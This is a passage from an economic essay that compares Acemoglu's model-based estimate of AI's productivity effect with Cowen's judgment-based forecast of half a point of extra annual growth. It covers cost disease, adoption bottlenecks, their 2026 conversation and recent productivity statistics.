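Cowen is also fairly sure that the model could not predict that TFP "moves around as much as it does". He gives no figures, but the economist Robert Gordon estimated in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that US TFP grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.6 percent from 1970 to 1994, 1.0 percent from 1994 to 2004, and 0.4 percent from 2004 to 2014.

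A forecasting model that could not have produced such changes may be missing their cause, and would then fail to predict the effect if that cause returned during the forecast period. The acceleration after 1994 added about 0.4 percentage points a year, or roughly 4 percent over a decade. In Acemoglu's formula, a technology affecting his 4.6 percent of tasks would have to cut their cost by nearly 90 percent to produce the same gain. At his average saving of 14.4 percent, it would have to affect about 28 percent of tasks.

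One can answer Cowen's literal question by noting that Acemoglu estimates only how much higher TFP will be with AI than without it, not total TFP growth. Many other things affect TFP, including recessions, when firms keep workers and machines that they aren't fully using. If such causes add 1 percent a year to TFP in one decade and almost nothing in the next, AI could still add 0.66 percent over each decade.

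But the reply doesn't show that the method can detect a productivity surge caused by a new technology. The full model could represent one through the multiplier B(N) and a separate term for the general productivity of capital, but Acemoglu holds both constant for ten years. In the July 2026 episode of Conversations with Tyler, Acemoglu said that automation and the creation of new tasks advance at different rates in different periods. A forecast that assumes no new tasks will miss a period in which their creation speeds up.

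Acemoglu also cites a historical reason to expect little from AI at first. Jeremy Greenwood and Mehmet Yorukoglu predicted that productivity would stay flat for at least 20 years after digital technologies arrived, because firms have to reorganize before they benefit. He does not lower his estimate to account for such a delay. He also notes that fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019.

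A fairer test than Cowen's would apply the formula to an earlier technology. An economist in 1990 could have listed the office tasks that computers were about to make cheaper, estimated the savings, and applied the formula. The list would not have included web search or online shops, because nobody was doing those tasks yet. Comparing the result with what computers later added to TFP would show how much the method tends to miss, but neither Acemoglu's paper nor Cowen's post includes this comparison.

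## Cowen's own forecast, the reception and Acemoglu's 2026 reply

Cowen bases his own growth forecast on the history of earlier technologies and his judgment rather than a formula. He first published it eight months before he criticized Acemoglu's paper and has barely changed it since.

### Half a percentage point a year

In an August 2023 Bloomberg column, which Marginal Revolution excerpted in *The economic impact of AI*, Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add between a quarter and half a percentage point to annual US growth. He calculated that over fifty years, income per person would rise from $80,000 to almost $215,000 with 2 percent annual growth, or to almost $275,000 with 2.5 percent.

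Cowen's main precedent was the Industrial Revolution. British growth averaged about 0.6 percent a year from 1760 to 1780, and only about 2.4 percent even in its strongest period, from 1831 to 1873. This growth transformed living standards because it continued for decades. Cowen argued that it could not go much faster because each advance depended on others. A steel factory might need a railroad nearby, and the railroad companies first had to agree on a track gauge.

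He also pointed to the development of South Korea, China and India, which brought many potential researchers and inventors into the world economy. Yet US growth was higher on average in the 1960s than it has been recently. Nobody knows how slowly the US would have grown without those people, so the comparison shows only that their contribution did not outweigh whatever else was slowing growth.

In an aside in his April 2024 post on Acemoglu's paper, Cowen called a TFP increase of 0.71 percentage points plausible. The number makes sense only as an annual figure. That would be a bigger claim than his own forecast, because the number is higher and GDP normally rises by more than TFP. He has not repeated it or made it a forecast.

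By February 2025 Cowen had settled on the top of his original range. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) put the boost to growth at half a percentage point a year and called this "very much a guess". He gave the same figure in a keynote in New York in May 2026. In *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Cowen expected growth to rise from 2 to 2.5 percent, not to the 20 or 40 percent that some people in Silicon Valley predict. Cowen thinks the extra half point would be enough to keep the US national debt manageable.

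AI models improved enormously over those three years, but his forecast did not change. He would not see this as a problem, because he has never based the number on doubts about the technology. He says he is about as optimistic about AI's future capabilities as the people in the field he listens to. In *Tyler Cowen*, an interview for the software company Sana's podcast, he said he would raise his estimate immediately if he saw inefficient institutions working as hard as they could to adopt AI.

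### Why he expects no more

Cowen thinks much of the economy will adopt AI slowly, including government, higher education, nonprofits and the worst parts of health care. By his estimate, these sectors make up 40 to 50 percent of US GDP. Their share also tends to grow because of what economists call cost disease, in which people spend a larger part of their income on things that don't get cheaper to make as other products do.

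Suppose people spend half their money on software and half on schooling, and always consume the two in the same proportion. If the cost of producing software halves and the cost of schooling stays the same, the economy can produce a third more of both, and software's share of spending falls from a half to a third. Even if software became free, the economy could produce only twice as much as it did originally, because all its workers would be employed in schooling.

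This limits growth, but not to a very low rate. Doubling output in ten years takes growth of about 7 percent a year. If 45 percent of the economy gained nothing from AI, the other 55 percent would need to grow only 0.9 points a year faster to produce the extra half point of annual growth that Cowen forecasts. He must therefore expect fairly modest gains even where firms adopt AI.

He expects that for two reasons. One is that people and regulators become the bottleneck. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs would still depend on how fast the US Food and Drug Administration approved them. In a quotation reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), Cowen said that stronger AI makes the weaknesses of everything else matter more, and he listed energy, data, regulation, slow institutions and human stupidity.

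Cowen uses the O-ring model, named after the part that failed on the space shuttle Challenger, for the extreme case. The model describes work in which the worst performer determines how well the whole group does. A basketball team with one poor defender, for example, will keep giving up open shots however good the other four are. He expects people to be the worst performers in many teams that include AI, which would waste most of a better model's extra intelligence.

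Joel Hellermark, the founder of Sana, suggested to Cowen that a firm could respond by taking the people out, and gave call centers as an example. Cowen agreed that call centers would be much more fully automated in less than ten years, but said they were a small part of the economy. Coding was the important exception, where he thought the revolution had already happened. He expects people to stay involved in most of the economy for another 20 or 30 years. His forecast depends heavily on that judgment, and he offers little evidence for it beyond his low opinion of institutions such as universities.

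His other reason is that new technologies usually spread more slowly than even well-informed observers expect. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread. Cowen thinks AI will be faster, but he notes that US growth has rarely been far from 2 percent a year, through depressions, wars and several technological revolutions. He admits he can't explain this, and says anyone else who can't should distrust forecasts far from 2 percent.

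That advice is in tension with Cowen's April 2024 complaint that Acemoglu's model could not explain why TFP varies so much, though the two don't contradict each other, because TFP growth can vary while GDP growth stays fairly close to 2 percent. But if steady growth is a reason to expect little from AI, it supports Acemoglu's forecast at least as well as Cowen's.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked Cowen what he would say to a farmer in 2000 BC who cited bottlenecks as a reason to doubt that growth could ever reach 2 percent a year. Cowen replied that he and the farmer would agree it was going to take a long time. With this answer he defended his forecast for the coming decades, but he also conceded that bottlenecks delay faster growth without ruling it out.

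Cowen's figure of 0.5 doesn't follow from any of this reasoning. He says that the standard growth models, including those of Robert Solow and Paul Romer, won't give reliable answers about AI, which he compares to alien technology landing in the backyard. His objection to Acemoglu's method therefore applies to most formal forecasts. Because his own figure doesn't come from a formal model, nobody can check it the way Aghion and Bunel could check Acemoglu's, by changing an input and recalculating.

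### Comparing the two forecasts

Acemoglu's headline figure is the total gain in TFP over ten years, while Cowen's is an annual addition to overall economic growth. The table converts both to the same units.

| Forecast | Measure | Percentage points a year | Percent over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, April 2024 | TFP | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| Acemoglu, April 2024 | GDP | 0.11 to 0.18 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
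| Cowen, low end, 2023 | GDP | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Cowen, high end in 2023 and his figure since 2025 | GDP | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| Cowen's aside, April 2024 | TFP | 0.71 | 7.3 |

Cowen's 5.1 percent forecast for GDP is roughly three to five times as large as Acemoglu's, depending on which end of Acemoglu's GDP range is used. It is seven times Acemoglu's 0.71 percent, but that figure is for TFP. The low end of Cowen's 2023 range is only 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as Acemoglu's GDP forecast. Given how uncertain both men say they are, that low end hardly conflicts with Acemoglu's range.

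The ten-year totals also assume that Cowen's half point starts at once and continues every year. He has never given it a start date, and he told Sana that the real advances, from using AI to improve science, could take ten years or more in many areas. A later start would bring his total for the first decade closer to Acemoglu's.

Acemoglu's formula can also produce a number like Cowen's. If using AI were profitable on every exposed task, TFP would rise by about 3.1 percent and GDP by about 4.8 percent, based on the April paper's lower ratio of GDP to TFP. Cowen could have used this method, which he calls misleading, to reach his forecast without counting new goods, better science or the closure of weak firms.

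Cowen might answer that the gains he emphasized in 2024 are mostly missing from growth statistics. He came close to saying so in the Sana interview. A cure for pancreatic cancer, he said, would lower the price of a cure from infinity to some finite sum, and he didn't know how anyone could turn that into a growth rate. He had used the same point in 2024 to argue that Acemoglu's estimate left out large gains, and in 2026 he used it to explain why measured growth would rise by only half a point while life changed a great deal. His forecast therefore understates how much he expects AI to improve people's lives.

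### Reactions to the paper and to Cowen

One of the few responses to Cowen's post itself came from the linguistics blog Language Log, which set the two economists' views side by side and raised the harm that automated bureaucracy does. Acemoglu's formula omits this harm. If an insurer replaces its claims staff with software, the formula includes the wages saved but not the hours customers spend appealing wrong decisions. Acemoglu's separate calculation for harmful new tasks would also omit this harm, because it would come from doing an existing task badly.

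Most of the discussion in 2024, including the press coverage, was about Acemoglu's paper rather than Cowen's response. The LessWrong essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticized the paper's treatment of new tasks, as Cowen had. This agreement lends Cowen some support on that point, but not on trade, weak firms or welfare.

Cowen's growth forecast has also drawn criticism as too low. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree with him that economic forces will hold AI back, and they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. But they regard 4 to 5 percent a year as a reasonable baseline. If growth without AI would be about 2 percent, their baseline implies that AI will add 2 to 3 points a year, four to six times as much as Cowen expects.

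### The conversation of July 2026

Cowen and Acemoglu discussed the estimate on July 15, 2026, when they recorded an episode of Conversations with Tyler about Acemoglu's new book. Cowen noted that Anthropic had become a trillion-dollar AI company with rapidly growing revenue, and that models seemed to be improving at an accelerating pace. He asked whether Acemoglu wanted to revise his estimate.

Acemoglu said yes, and divided the paper into three parts. The first was a way of thinking about AI, in which it raises productivity "through doing new things" and through cost savings on what people already do. The second was an attempt to put numbers on this, and the third was a reply to the "crazy estimates" coming from the industry. He said he would write the first and third parts exactly the same way. The numbers would be different because models had advanced faster than he expected, but the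 applications that most businesses need to use them had developed "pretty sluggishly". On balance, he would revise his estimate up "a little bit, but not radically".

Acemoglu gave no new figure. Even if he doubled the old one, TFP would rise by only about 1.4 percent over ten years and GDP by between 2.2 and 3.6 percent, still well short of Cowen's 5.1 percent. He said his view could change further if AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, helped developers build applications that small and medium-sized firms could buy off the shelf within two or three years. He called this a game-changer, though he expected progress to be slower. So both men see adoption as the main constraint.

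In summarizing his framework, Acemoglu also gives new things as much importance as cost savings, although his 2024 estimate counts only the savings. Earlier in the conversation, Cowen had said that new tasks often come from machines and computers. Acemoglu agreed completely and hoped AI would bring both automation and new tasks. The obvious question was why Acemoglu had valued new tasks at zero in his forecast, but Cowen didn't ask it.

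Acemoglu still saw little sign that AI was doing anything new in his own field. Asked whether it would increase his output of papers, he said that economists were using it mainly to save labor, and that he knew of nobody, himself included, who used it to generate ideas they could not have had before. He also put less emphasis on government than in 2024, when he had written that the better outcomes might require new institutions, policies and regulations. He now said AI that helps workers do new or more sophisticated things should come first from a change in what technology companies aspire to, with public policy in a supporting role. He rejected the idea of a regulator deciding which AI is good for workers.

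Cowen pointed instead to the information technology boom of the late 1990s, which he said now looks unexciting but raised productivity growth by at least half a percentage point between 1995 and 1998. He said he would be shocked if AI did not do at least as much, and he asked whether Acemoglu would accept half a point as a prediction. Acemoglu said that such an increase would be amazing and that he wished it were so.

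When Cowen pressed him, Acemoglu replied that the investments behind the boom had been going on for the previous twenty years. Productivity growth from 1980, or from the mid-1970s, to just before the 2008 financial crisis was not especially fast, though it included some fast periods. He expects the same pattern between 2024 and 2034, with one or two years of very rapid growth.

If AI added half a percentage point to productivity growth in each of two years and nothing in the other eight, productivity would be 1 percent higher at the end of the decade, compared with 5.1 percent if it added half a point every year. Acemoglu can therefore accept everything Cowen says about 1995 to 1998 and change his own forecast very little. His reply is less convincing if AI's long build-up is already mostly over. Cowen's comparison treats AI in 2026 like computers in 1995, after two decades of investment,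 and neither man argued about whether that is the right date.

Cowen's comparison has a weakness of its own. In the Sana interview, he used the same years to explain why AI would not do much better than half a point, since the limit is how quickly people adopt a technology, not how good it is. But if adoption is the limit, AI could be better than the software of 1995 and still fall short of half a point, because firms could be slower to reorganize around it.

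Cowen argued almost entirely about the estimate. He did not repeat his methodological objections about the model's single good, the closure of weak firms or the use of TFP to measure welfare.

### What the productivity figures show so far

US productivity has grown faster in the 2020s than in the decade before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) puts TFP growth in private nonfarm businesses at 1.0 percent a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. The difference, 0.4 points, looks like support for Cowen. But the later period began three years before the release of ChatGPT and includes the pandemic, and the years within it don't follow the spread of AI. TFP grew by 1.5 percent in 2024 and by only 0.8 percent in 2025, when more firms were using AI. (The 2025 figure is preliminary.)

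More recent figures cover only labor productivity, or output per hour, which also rises when workers get more equipment. It grew at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page. Over a full year it grew 2.1 percent, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

Such figures also rise and fall with demand. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes this effect. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) reports that labor productivity grew by 0.2 percent on this measure in the year to the end of 2025. He concludes that the economy would be lucky if AI matched even the short-lived computer boom.

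A low figure doesn't prove that AI is doing little, though. Cowen told Sana that an employee who uses AI to write a memo in ten minutes instead of four hours often takes the saved time as leisure. If the employee is still officially at work, the statistics show the same output from the same hours.

Revisions to productivity data can be larger than the effect Acemoglu predicts. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of labor productivity growth in the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year, mainly because it had lowered its count of hours worked. Acemoglu expects AI to add 0.11 to 0.18 percentage points a year to GDP growth.

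Even complete data for the decade might not settle the matter. Cowen's forecast for annual GDP growth is between 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points higher than Acemoglu's. Suppose that recessions, oil prices and other events unrelated to AI typically move growth up or down by one point in a year. They would still move the ten-year average by about 0.3 points, which is nearly the whole difference between the two forecasts.
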